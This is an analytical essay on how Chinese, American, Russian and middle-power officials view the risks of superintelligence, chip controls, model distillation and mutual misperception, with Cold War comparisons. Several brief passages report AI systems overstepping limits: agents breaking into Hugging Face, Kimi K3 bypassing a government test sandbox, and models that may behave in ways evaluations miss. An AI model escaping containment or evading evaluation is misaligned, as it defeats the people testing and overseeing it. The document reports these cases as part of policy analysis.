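The leap is close to what Western writers call an intelligence explosion. By 2025, people working for a Chinese regulator thought something like the arrival of superintelligence was possible enough to belong on an official list of risks, though not necessarily likely, since such lists include remote dangers. The rules that companies must work with concern present systems. Under the May 2026 guidelines on AI agents, developers are to improve their ability to detect, block and reverse improper behaviour, and to leave final decisions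 to the user.

Xi himself said on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, that AI should "always remain under human control" and that the authorities should pay close attention to risks arising within the technology as well as from its use. This is the most authoritative Chinese statement on the subject, but it was part of a broader speech. Qiushi's *Working Together to Build a Just and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (2026) sets out Xi's four points, with openness and innovation before risk. The other two are exchange between civilisations and better global governance.

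Party media have kept repeating the second point. People's Daily's *Accelerating the Building of a Safe and Controllable AI Development System* (2026), published on 1 December, calls safety and controllability an increasingly important condition of high-quality development. Foreign readers can easily read too much into the phrase, because in Chinese technology policy "controllable" has long also meant free from dependence on foreign suppliers. An official who wants controllable AI may be worried about reliance on American chips as well as rogue AI. Xi's words about human control are harder to read as a reference to foreign suppliers.

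The strongest warning came in November from *Qiushi*, in *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, published under the byline Qing Yuan (2026). The essay says that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, that advanced agents show signs of continuing self-improvement, and that conventional tests cannot predict the limits of what these agents can do. It warns that during an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and that there might even be major risks to human survival.

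Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026). The warning is only one sentence in a long essay, but the editors evidently stood by it, since they kept it when they republished part of the essay online on 27 November as *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (Qiushi, 2026).

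Two years earlier, Sheehan (2024) judged in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that AI safety was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological advancement. In the *Qiushi* essay, which fits that description, Qing Yuan blames the lack of cooperation on "individual countries" that treat AI as a security matter and repeatedly impose export controls.

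An AI that breaks free would threaten China no matter who built it, and Qing Yuan does not say whose models show signs of doing so. The obvious example is the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, but Chinese models have also escaped containment. Reuters reports that in August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox that the British government's AI Security Institute was using to test it.

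The two kinds of danger call for different policies. If the problem is a hostile government with better AI, China should hurry to catch up, but if it is machines that nobody can control, China would be safer if everybody slowed down, itself included. Xi and his officials want to catch up, and they present safety as something to secure along the way. *Defining AI Safety Scientifically* (2026), an editorial in the business newspaper Yicai, takes the same position. It compares the fear of losing control of AI to early fears of steam engines and cars, and says that people should steer rather than brake.

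### Why chip controls look like containment

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train and run AI. American officials say the controls are meant to keep military technology from a rival. Chen described them in his fourth risk without naming the United States. He wrote that certain countries have built up advantages in basic theory, model design and computing power, and use them "in the name of national security" to blacklist companies, restrict technology, monopolise standards and build closed systems.

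This reading follows from AI's place in China's plans. Xi calls AI a strategic technology that is leading a new industrial transformation. Summarising Xi's instructions, Chen wrote that whoever seizes the opportunities of new sectors such as AI will "grasp the pulse of the times", in Cowhig's translation. If growth depends on AI and AI depends on chips, then restricting China's access to chips limits how rich and powerful it can become. The controls are therefore a perceived threat to China's rank. They could also affect regime survival indirectly, since the party bases much of its claim to rule on making the country stronger.

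The controls are also hard to limit to military uses. The same chips can run a targeting system, a hospital's diagnostic software or a factory, so a rule that denies them to the army also denies them to much of the economy. Chinese officials can also point to Americans who say openly that they want to hold China back. Kuo reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, backed restrictions on chip sales as one of several measures to slow China's progress enough to widen the American lead. Amodei was speaking for a company, but officials in Beijing may not see it as separate from the state.

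Chinese commentators readily interpret American technology controls as containment. Zhang, in *How to Keep a Firm Hold on the Initiative in AI Governance*, accuses some Western countries of politicizing technology through blockades and a "small yard, high fence". The Biden administration used that phrase to describe strict controls on a narrow range of technologies, and meant it to be reassuring. Zhang sees the policy as an attempt to use AI to contain other countries' development.

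The complaint is useful to Beijing whether or not leaders believe it. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures that a few developed countries hold 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital. Citing these figures puts China on the side of the countries left behind, many of which it hopes to win over by offering computing power and training. Chen's own account of the Iran war also supports the American case, because if AI decides who holds the initiative on the battlefield, a rival has a real military reason to restrict it.

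China's spending is better evidence of what its leaders believe than their complaints are. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that China should rely on itself in AI and use its system for mobilising resources nationwide, as Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) reports. Replacing American chips is slow and expensive, so a government would have little reason to do it if it expected American export controls to be brief or harmless. China might still have done some of this without the controls, since building domestic industry is also an economic goal.

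### Does Beijing expect American superintelligence to end its rule?

Such a fear requires all four beliefs, about the technology's arrival, America's lead, China's defences and American intentions, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The evidence is strongest on American intentions. Chen wrote as though foreign enemies were already using AI to undermine the party, and the concern predates his article. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2023) opposed using an advantage in AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' social systems. Many Chinese officials would probably expect a much stronger American AI to be used for the same purposes.

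Officials also accept that the United States is ahead, at least in part. Chen listed basic theory, model design and computing power among the advantages of the country he did not name. *Global AI Governance and China's Approach*, an undated draft by Tsinghua University and the technology company Alibaba, says that the United States leads in both technology and industrial use, and that AI could change the balance of power between states.

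The available sources contain almost nothing on whether superintelligence would defeat China's defences. Chen discussed infrastructure, secrets and battlefield advantage. Qing Yuan worries that faster military decisions and algorithmic errors could escalate a conflict. Neither suggests that American AI could take away China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

The frameworks of 2024 and 2025 and the *Qiushi* essay show that officials take seriously the possibility that superintelligence is coming. In January 2026, *People's Daily* published a dialogue on the subject in which the commentator Peng Fei interviewed Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one of China's best-known researchers on AI safety. In *Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence*, Peng and Zeng (2026) contrast people's enthusiasm for artificial general intelligence with the way they talk about superintelligence.

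*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), records that Zeng signed a call to pause giant AI experiments and warned that it may take decades to give superintelligent systems practical reasons to protect humankind. MIRI is an American group that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. It was looking for Chinese allies, so its collection is useful for identifying who in China is worried but is a poor guide to how common the worry is.

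However, there is also much evidence that leaders see AI as a technology they should govern and spread. Xi's 2025 instruction was to put applications first. The main national plan, "AI Plus", aims to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Cowhig's summary of the plan includes automated research as one use among many, along with intelligent cars, care for the elderly, and robots on farms and in factories.

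China's policy on open models is better evidence of its leaders' views than the plans are. Chinese companies release the weights of strong models, so anyone can download and run them. According to a Caixin headline, Xi put proposals that included open-source AI to the BRICS countries on the day Chen's article appeared. Leaders who thought the next model or two might decide who rules the world would be unlikely to encourage companies to give them away. But open release also suits a country that is behind, because it wins users and undercuts its rival's prices, and Beijing could end it quickly if a Chinese company pulled ahead.

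Some leading Chinese scientists doubt that the American approach will produce what its backers expect. Wu Jiangxing of the Chinese Academy of Engineering told a conference in January 2026 that AI competition is a marathon with an unclear finishing line (Ma, 2026, *Generative AI Is Evolving Faster*). He thinks the winner will be the country that spreads AI most efficiently through its economy, even if another country makes the breakthroughs. He also argues that the computers underneath AI will always have flaws, and that errors in large models can never be fully removed because they come from the statistics of the training data.

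Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, objects to scaling, the practice of improving language models by giving them more data and computing power. He compares the resulting models to parrots that repeat what they have heard, and prefers systems that, like crows, solve many problems from little data.

Scepticism of this kind would make an American lead in large models less frightening, if the leadership shares it. China may still want general AI. In 2023 Zhu urged the government to pursue it as the country had once pursued the atomic bomb. *AI Development, Application and Governance in China and the United States* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, June 2026), a collection by Tsinghua University scholars, contains a chapter by Lu Chuanying on the two countries' different paths to AGI, so at least some experts who advise on policy think China is on its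 own path. The sceptics' case has also become harder to make because, months after Wu spoke, unreleased American models found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. The companies announced that discovery on 5 December, after every Chinese text quoted here had appeared.

No Chinese leader says American superintelligence would end the party's rule, but this is weak evidence that they don't fear it. Leaders who believed it would have good reasons to keep quiet, since saying so would frighten their own officials, tell Washington how valuable its lead was, and suggest a motive for sabotage. China's open models and emphasis on applications are stronger evidence, because both would be serious mistakes for a government that privately expected whoever reached superintelligence first to gain a decisive advantage.

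China's leadership probably does not now believe that the United States will build superintelligence first and use it against the party, or sees this only as a remote possibility. It does seem to believe that the United States is hostile, is ahead, and is trying to stay ahead by keeping China down. Because it already assumes hostility, a change of mind about the technology alone could quickly increase its fear. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a Chinese leader puts the chance that superintelligence is coming at 0.3, the chance that the Americans would have it well before China at 0.7, the chance that it would overcome China's defences at 0.4, and the chance that Washington would then use it against the party at 0.9. Multiplied together, these give about 0.08. If a breakthrough convinced the leader that superintelligence was almost certain and he raised the first figure to 0.9,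 the result would triple to about 0.23.

### Fear and readiness to negotiate

Daniel Remler, an American analyst of technology policy, cautions against inferring from Chinese warnings about loss of control that Beijing is ready to negotiate. Foreigners who want an agreement on AI tend to welcome these warnings as a sign that Beijing would accept limits, but Chinese officials could fear runaway AI and still think that an agreement would freeze the American lead, or that Washington would break it.

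Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, drew a similar conclusion from Chen's article, which came out shortly before American and Chinese officials were due to discuss AI. He told Kuo that Beijing saw the talks as part of a rivalry rather than a shared humanitarian mission, and that it would never give up data sovereignty or political security for an international safety agreement. Chen did call for deeper international cooperation, but listed it last among his remedies.

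Some evidence points the other way. Scholars from Tsinghua and Brookings have held 14 rounds of unofficial dialogue on AI and security since October 2019, and in May 2026 the two presidents agreed to open government talks. Sun Lei, China's deputy representative at the United Nations, also urged governments in September to approach military AI cautiously to avoid miscalculation and an arms race.

Since rival blocs cannot agree on everything soon, Qing Yuan proposes starting cooperation with low-sensitivity subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, and building trust through projects with visible results. Elsewhere, the essay lists military AI control and joint risk assessment among the areas where cooperation has stalled because the great powers trust each other less and less. Under the proposed order, the two governments would turn last to the models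 that might threaten human survival.

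## What do American leaders fear from Chinese AI, and what do other states fear from both?

American leaders talk about Chinese AI mainly as a competitor that must not overtake their own, and they seldom explain what would follow if it did. The United States might lose its place as the strongest country, or lose a war, most likely over Taiwan. In the extreme case, China might become strong enough to dictate to Americans, who would no longer govern themselves. Each fear needs its own evidence, because a country can fall to second place without losing a war, and can lose a distant war and still choose its own government.

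American officials, legislators and companies argue in public, so they leave much more evidence of their fears than their Chinese counterparts do. Most are also promoting something, such as a bill or a budget, and presenting China as a threat helps their case.

### Trump on winning

In September 2026, Americans were debating whether AI companies should slow down. An Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that AI might kill everyone, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower pace. President Trump said he had no worries about AI ending humanity, according to Știrile ProTV's *Trump respinge scenariul extincției provocate de AI*. He did worry that the United States would be in a very bad position if it lost the AI race, and he put its lead over China at about a year.

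On 13 September, the day Chen Yixin's article appeared, Trump told reporters that he wanted to keep the lead "because whoever wins AI wins" (News, *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China*, 2026). He also thought that winning would help address the technology's risks (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Later that month he said that the race would have a winner and a loser and that nobody could come second, according to the Russian newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets.

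Trump did not explain in any of these remarks what China would do if it won. In the same conversation on 13 September, he called Beijing "very fair with us" in recent years and said that Xi wanted to get along. If he thought a Chinese lead would end American independence, he would probably not talk this way about Xi, though he might before a summit. His remarks are consistent with a fear of losing first place.

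Trump also invoked China in answering a public that was worried about AI itself. In posts the following week he wrote that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centres, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*. In a Quinnipiac University poll cited in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, 71 per cent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73 per cent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, though neither question measured fear of Chinese AI.

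President Trump's use of the word "superintelligence" is poor evidence of what he expects. On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official writing, complaining that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the order applies the new term to the technologies the law already calls AI. An American official who now promises leadership in superintelligence may therefore mean existing AI, including software that answers questions about passports.

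Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. The Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* the risk of not leading was great, particularly because of what adversaries could do, but he did not describe those capabilities.

### The Manhattan Project proposal

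The most dramatic official proposal came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China. Its *2024 Report to Congress* proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a defence priority rating for the goods they need. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, which defined AGI as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. That definition is closer to superintelligence than to the usual meaning of AGI.

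They wrote that China's technological progress threatened American economic and military leadership, might erode deterrence in the Pacific and could tip the global balance of power. These fears, about rank and a regional war, were more ordinary than the race to AGI they proposed in response. They found that the United States led in advanced chips, computing power and AI models. They described China as developing AI for economic growth and for military uses such as drones and "cognitive warfare", and reported no Chinese crash programme to build AGI. Their case for a race therefore rested on what AGI might do for whoever got it first, with little evidence that China was racing to build it.

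The commissioners also warned that China wants a world in which the United States and its democratic allies are weak and authoritarian states can threaten their neighbours. Such a world would be dangerous for countries such as Taiwan and the Philippines, but Americans would still govern themselves.

The commission has no power to make policy. Its 2025 report said that whoever leads in quantum technology and AI "will control the encryption of the digital economy", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). AI did find weaknesses in widely used encryption in December 2026, but the companies that found them were American. By then the commission was more concerned with factories. The U.S.-China Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that China can use cheap open models across its manufacturing base, collect data from them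 that nobody else has, and build an advantage that chip controls may not stop.

### War, infrastructure and dependence

Military fears are clearest in the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August. It lists potential adversaries' investment in military technology, their theft of American research and their search for ways to offset American superiority. Its goal for the United States is "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space, but a "competitive advantage" in military AI. This lower goal for AI suggests that officials do not expect it to decide every future war, although the wording may only reflect how fast the field changes. Officials also want nuclear forces that can survive an attack, so they do not take second-strike capability for granted.

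The commission's 2026 report gives specific reasons to fear war with China. Its members say that China's armed forces are seeking Nvidia's best chips for military AI (UA.News, *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*) and that China is making steady progress towards being ready to invade Taiwan in 2027 (Bill Gertz, *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*). Better AI could make American forces in the region easier to find and hit. After a defeat there, the United States would have fewer allies and less influence, but it would not be occupied.

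Gertz also quotes the commission on Chinese cyber operations against critical infrastructure, attempts to co-opt American officials and "AI-enhanced influence campaigns aimed at the U.S. public". These complaints come closest to a fear for self-government and are very similar to Chen's complaints about foreign enemies. But the commission describes China interfering with an elected government, which is far less than replacing or commanding it.

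American leaders' newest worry is dependence on Chinese AI. In a November foreword to a report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen compared China's open models to equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American phone carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and it worked, and removing it cost billions of dollars. The committee found that Chinese models were already in wide use across the American economy and might behave in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Radio Free Asia reported that the commission wants independent security assessments and time-limited permits before anyone uses such models in critical infrastructure, national security or work with sensitive personal data.

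The comparison with Huawei is imperfect, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides. But the company would still depend on Chinese developers for the next version, and it might never discover a flaw hidden in the current one. A hostile government could use such a flaw to steal data or disrupt a power company, which would give China leverage over American decisions but not control of them.

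### The distillation advisory

In September 2026 American agencies accused six Chinese companies of maliciously copying American models through distillation, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026). In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to many questions, which costs much less than doing the original research. Washington had made a similar accusation in April, and the Chinese embassy called the allegations baseless.

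The accusation is that distillation shrinks the American lead. Distillation can keep a Chinese company a few months behind an American one, but it cannot put the Chinese company in front, because once it catches up there is no better model to copy. The House committee believes that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities taken from American models. If so, China is a weaker independent competitor than it appears, and American officials have less reason to expect it to reach superintelligence first. But a company could use the money and chips it saves by copying for original research.

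American estimates of how far China trails in AI vary widely, and the people who make them have reasons to favour particular figures. AsiaOne cites the White House adviser David Sacks, who put China three to six months behind in 2025, and the Commerce Department, which in 2026 put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best. Trump's estimate of a year is the most reassuring for Americans, and he gave it while defending his record. Clement Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, said in August that Chinese developers might start to dominate at the frontier by the end of 2026 or in 2027. His company's business is distributing open models, which are China's speciality.

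### Claims that America's survival is at stake

People outside government describe a much greater danger. In Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote that if Beijing were ahead and close to an AI that could improve itself, American national security would be "deeply and existentially threatened", whether or not Beijing could control the system. They expect an intelligence explosion to widen the leader's advantage in both attack and defence. In the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that the survival of the free world depended on reaching it first.

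Both arguments assume that a small lead would grow quickly and that the resulting advantage would overcome nuclear retaliation. Neither has happened yet, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Aschenbrenner are forecasting, while the commission was mostly describing things China already does.

Some people who make this argument stand to gain from it. Schmidt, a former head of Google, invests in AI and military technology, and Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said in September that "you cannot do safety from second place". Chip controls that hold back Chinese developers help Anthropic sell its models.

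Nvidia's commercial interest is the opposite of Anthropic's, as is the view of its co-founder, Jensen Huang. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, lists Huang among those who see self-improving AI as a normal step in the technology's development and think that tighter controls would only speed up China's move to its own chips. Each company's estimate of the danger suits its business, which is a reason to check their arguments against other evidence. But Anthropic has also argued, against its commercial interest, for limits on its own pace, provided that controls slow China down at the same time.

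### Divisions in Washington

The Trump administration's conduct suggests that it has not decided whether Chinese superintelligence would end American independence. Late in 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, a powerful chip though not its best. A government convinced of that danger would have had good reason to refuse. Supporters of such sales reply that China is easier to control if it relies on American chips. Someone with some fear of China could hold that view, but it assumes that Washington will have time to use its leverage.

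In November 2026 the government instead tightened its controls, with a rule that stopped Chinese developers from freely renting American chips in overseas data centres. According to Rhodium Group, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, although such rules are the Commerce Department's responsibility. Commerce had earlier stalled for months on restricting a Singapore company under investigation for supplying Chinese customers with American computing power, despite pressure from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

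Rhodium Group also estimated that if Washington enforces the controls strictly, the American advantage in computing power in 2027 would be twelvefold rather than sixfold. If Trump makes deals instead, the advantage would peak at about sevenfold in 2027 and fall to between threefold and fivefold by 2030. An official who expects self-improving AI within two years will see the difference as decisive, while one who expects gradual progress will see a large lead in either case and may prefer the revenue.

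Congress broadly agrees on competing with China, and Axios (2025) found bipartisan support for it in early 2025, but members disagree about whether AI itself is the greater danger. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed pausing the most advanced AI development until the government had set safety rules. Representative Ro Khanna, a senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, asked American companies to disclose Chinese attempts to obtain the sensitive data behind their best models. The administration is also divided. The Los Angeles Times reports that frontier models had "spooked" parts of it by the summer, even though the president dismissed the dangers.

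Most of this evidence shows fear of losing primacy, and much of it shows fear of a war over Taiwan. There is little public evidence that officials expect Chinese AI to end American self-government. Their private fears may go further, since the House report has a classified annex and the commission receives secret briefings.

### How American and Chinese fears differ

| What could be lost | American officials | Chinese officials |
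|---|---|---|
| Rank | Losing a lead they believe they have | Washington keeping China down through chip controls |
| Security in a war | Weaker deterrence over Taiwan | American superiority in targeting, as in Iran |
| Government at home | Influence campaigns, hacking and dependence on Chinese models | Subversion that could end the party's rule |
| Control of AI | The president dismisses the danger, while some officials and legislators do not | Xi and party journals warn of it |

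Part of the difference comes from who is ahead. An American leader's fear depends heavily on whether China could get superintelligence first. In another invented example, there is a 0.8 chance that superintelligence is coming, a 0.1 chance that China would have it well ahead of the United States, a 0.5 chance that it would overcome American defences and a 0.6 chance that Beijing would then use it against the United States. The product is 0.024, less than a third of the 0.08 in the earlier Chinese example. If a Chinese breakthrough raised the chance of a Chinese lead to 0.3, the product would triple to 0.072.

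This helps explain why Washington concentrates on chips and copying, which affect the size of the lead. It also means the same news can frighten one side and reassure the other. An American breakthrough would make both governments think superintelligence is closer, but it would also lead Beijing to see an American monopoly as more likely and Washington to see a Chinese one as less likely.

The side that is behind also has less to lose from limits. Business Today reports that at the September summit Xi said AI must remain "under human control", while Trump stressed American leadership. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Los Angeles Times that China seemed more willing to discuss an agreement as it appeared to fall behind. Xi may be sincere about the danger, but slower progress at the frontier would also give Chinese companies time to catch up. Trump's indifference to the danger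 similarly suits a country that is ahead.

The American constitution carries on when a president loses an election, so a foreign propaganda campaign that helps one candidate threatens the fairness of the election and damages the political system without ending it. The Chinese Communist Party has no legal successor and treats losing power as the end of the political order, so the same cheap tools threaten its survival. American voters are easier to reach, however, because no censor blocks foreign networks of fake accounts.

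Americans also talk more about the technology's end point. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) observes that Washington sometimes frames AI policy as a "race to AGI", whereas discussion in Beijing centres on economic and industrial uses. If that still holds, the fear of a rival's superintelligence is more familiar in the United States than in China, even though the United States is less likely to suffer from one.

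### Russia

Russia has a nuclear arsenal comparable to America's but nothing close to a frontier AI programme. Vladimir Putin told students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would become the ruler of the world, and added that nobody should have a monopoly. He said this before modern language models existed, so it is weak evidence of what he thinks now. Hendrycks and Schmidt give Russia little chance of building superintelligence first, and expect Putin to resist an American bid for it much as Xi would.

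Russia is in one respect worse off than China, which can hope that its own AI will help defend it. Russia would have to protect its nuclear deterrent against a country with far better AI, or get outside help. Its arsenal is also the main reason other great powers treat it as an equal, so a breakthrough against submarines or missiles would reduce both its security and its rank. The White House strategy lists anti-submarine warfare and the Golden Dome missile shield among its priorities, which gives Russian planners a reason to worry even without superintelligence.

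Russian leaders have reacted to worries about future American capabilities before. When Putin unveiled the Poseidon torpedo and other new weapons in 2018, he presented them as an answer to American missile defence, which at the time could have stopped only a small fraction of Russia's warheads. Moscow may therefore respond to possible American AI capabilities long before they exist.

Russia's obvious source of help is China, which supplies 90 per cent of the sanctioned technology Russia imports, according to the American commission. But if Russia relied on Chinese AI to keep its missiles safe from the Americans, it would be trusting Beijing with something close to its survival, and a Chinese superintelligence could threaten those missiles too.

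### Middle powers

Most other countries have neither a frontier AI programme nor nuclear weapons, and their leaders talk more about dependence than about conquest. In January 2026 Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers". Hyperscalers are giant cloud companies, and Carney was describing the American ones as part of the problem even though Canada is a US ally.

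Washington and Beijing each warn these countries about the other. American legislators point to Huawei, and Chinese writers point to the concentration of models and investment in a few rich countries. Both warnings are partly right, since Washington can cut off a government that builds its public services on American AI, while using Chinese models instead brings the risks that worry the House committee.

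Chinese companies had been getting access to Nvidia chips through data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere, and the American rule of November 2026 added licence requirements for five countries, most of them in Southeast Asia. Governments in the region that wanted a data-centre industry found that its growth depended on a dispute between the United States and China.

States that rely on American AI also rely on the companies that build it to check it. On 29 September 2026, six of these companies signed a one-page accord with the White House that asks for internal controls, safety teams, outside audits and board oversight but creates no enforceable federal requirements. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* summarises an analysis by the publication India Narrative, which suggests that a major AI failure could lead governments to reconsider their dependence on American platforms.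 Changing supplier could be a response to a faulty product, but it would not protect governments from an AI that escaped human control, and they would have had no vote on the rules under which the company built it.

Close allies get somewhat better treatment, as Britain did over the December weaknesses in encryption. But even Britain, which has trusted the United States with its security for decades, got only an earlier warning about a discovery that American companies had made and would not publish.

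## Does each side know how threatening it looks to the other?

American and Chinese officials both complain about the other country's AI, but that does not show that either government understands how alarming its own AI looks. Governments have often misjudged how threatening they appear to others. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis traced this mistake to leaders' assumption that foreigners can see their peaceful intentions. The historian Herbert Butterfield had made a similar argument in 1951, writing that a statesman feels his own fear vividly but cannot enter into the fear that others have of him.

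An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose Washington thinks there is an even chance that China is aggressive, and China then greatly expands its AI programme. The probability of such an expansion is 0.9 if China is aggressive, 0.2 if it is peaceful and feels safe, and 0.8 if it is peaceful but frightened. If Washington assumes that a peaceful China would feel safe, the expansion raises its estimate of Chinese aggression from 50 to about 82 per cent (0.45 divided by 0.55). If it realises that a peaceful China would be frightened, the estimate rises only to about 53 per cent (0.45 divided by 0.85).

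The Cold War is a useful test of Jervis's argument because archives now show much of what both governments were thinking.

### Star Wars

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on shooting down nuclear missiles that critics soon nicknamed Star Wars. In the same speech he admitted that defences paired with offensive weapons "can be viewed as fostering an aggressive policy". Four days later, in *Pravda*, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov accused the United States of building forces for a first strike, and said that a shield against retaliation would leave the Soviet Union disarmed.

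Reagan responded by offering to share the technology. According to both the American and Soviet notes of the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev said he did not take the offer seriously because the Americans would not share even their dairy equipment. The summit broke up over his demand that the United States confine the programme to laboratories.

Reagan, then, had foreseen how the programme might look. His mistake was to think that his word would settle the matter in Moscow.

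Soviet fear of Star Wars was real but faded. Soviet physicists told their leaders that extra missiles and cheap decoys could defeat a shield. Pavel Podvig, who studied the papers of the Soviet arms official Vitaly Katayev, concluded that the programme had complicated arms talks but that Soviet experts came to think they could counter it. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to the programme as a condition of a treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

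### Able Archer

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, a regular exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Since 1981 the KGB had been running Operation RYaN, which required its officers abroad to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, such as lights burning late at the British Ministry of Defence. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, passed on these instructions and later published many of them. He explained that officers sent Moscow alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them.

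During the exercise, Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. American intelligence agencies discounted the episode, telling the president in May 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the evidence and criticised that judgement, warning that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". The government did not release the report until 2015.

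Historians have since challenged the board's version. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), used archives from former Warsaw Pact countries to argue that Soviet officers knew Able Archer was an exercise and never came close to ordering a strike. Mark Kramer, who has studied the Politburo's records, also doubts that its members thought an attack was coming. But RYaN is good evidence that Soviet leaders distrusted American intentions enough to spend years watching for a first strike.

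Reagan reached much the same conclusion. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended it. In his memoirs, he recalled his surprise at learning that many people at the top in Moscow were genuinely afraid of America. This took him almost three years as president, even though he and his advisers had better information on Soviet leaders than most people.

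### Missile defence and China's new silos

The Pentagon's 2010 *Ballistic Missile Defense Review* acknowledged that Chinese leaders were concerned that American defences might cancel out China's nuclear deterrent. That review and later ones said that the interceptors in Alaska and California were meant to stop attacks by countries such as North Korea, and that the United States would rely on its nuclear weapons to deter China.

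The answer is convincing to an American who rules out a first strike. The United States has 44 of these interceptors and China had roughly 200 warheads in 2020, so most would get through even if every interceptor hit its target. But a Chinese planner has to consider how many warheads would survive an American attack. If an attack destroyed 95 per cent of the 200, China would have ten left. Firing four interceptors at each, a common planning assumption, would take 40 of the 44. If China had 1,000 warheads, an attack that destroyed the same share would leave 50. The interceptors could engage only 11 of those, and the other 39 would face no defence.

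The United States projects that China will have about 1,000 operational nuclear warheads by 2030 and perhaps 1,500 by 2035, according to the Atlantic Council's *Deterrence in a two-peer world requires prudence*. The Council's analysts see China's new silos and higher readiness partly as an effort to help its force survive an attack and to counter American advantages.

Others in Washington give fear less weight. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, puts much of the blame for the decline of arms control on Moscow and Beijing, which rejected American offers of the restraint on missile defence they had sought. Chinese officials may have distrusted those offers, as Gorbachev distrusted Reagan's, but a government that simply wanted more warheads would also have rejected them. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment argues that Chinese leaders also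 expect a larger arsenal to make other countries treat China with more respect.

The American reassurance has weakened. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a missile shield against "peer" adversaries as well as rogue states, and in May China and Russia jointly condemned the plan as destabilising.

### What officials say about AI

No public American strategy seems to acknowledge China's fear of American AI as plainly as the 2010 review acknowledged its fear of American missile defence. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, opens with Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan does not discuss how that goal might look from Beijing.

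The closest official acknowledgement comes from the Pentagon's 2026 National Defense Strategy, which says the United States does not seek to "dominate", "strangle" or "humiliate" China, as quoted in War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*. The denial suggests that the Pentagon has heard these accusations. But it is about power in Asia, not AI, and the same strategy calls for a "favorable balance of power" in the region and a strong defence along the island chain off China's coast.

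Chinese officials seem equally reluctant to acknowledge American fear. When American AI executives warned about the technology in September 2026, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun talked of "fearmongering", which implies that someone is stirring up the fear. La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026) compares Chinese state media's reaction with Beijing's usual answer to criticism of its military spending, which is that China threatens nobody and Washington wants to hold it back.

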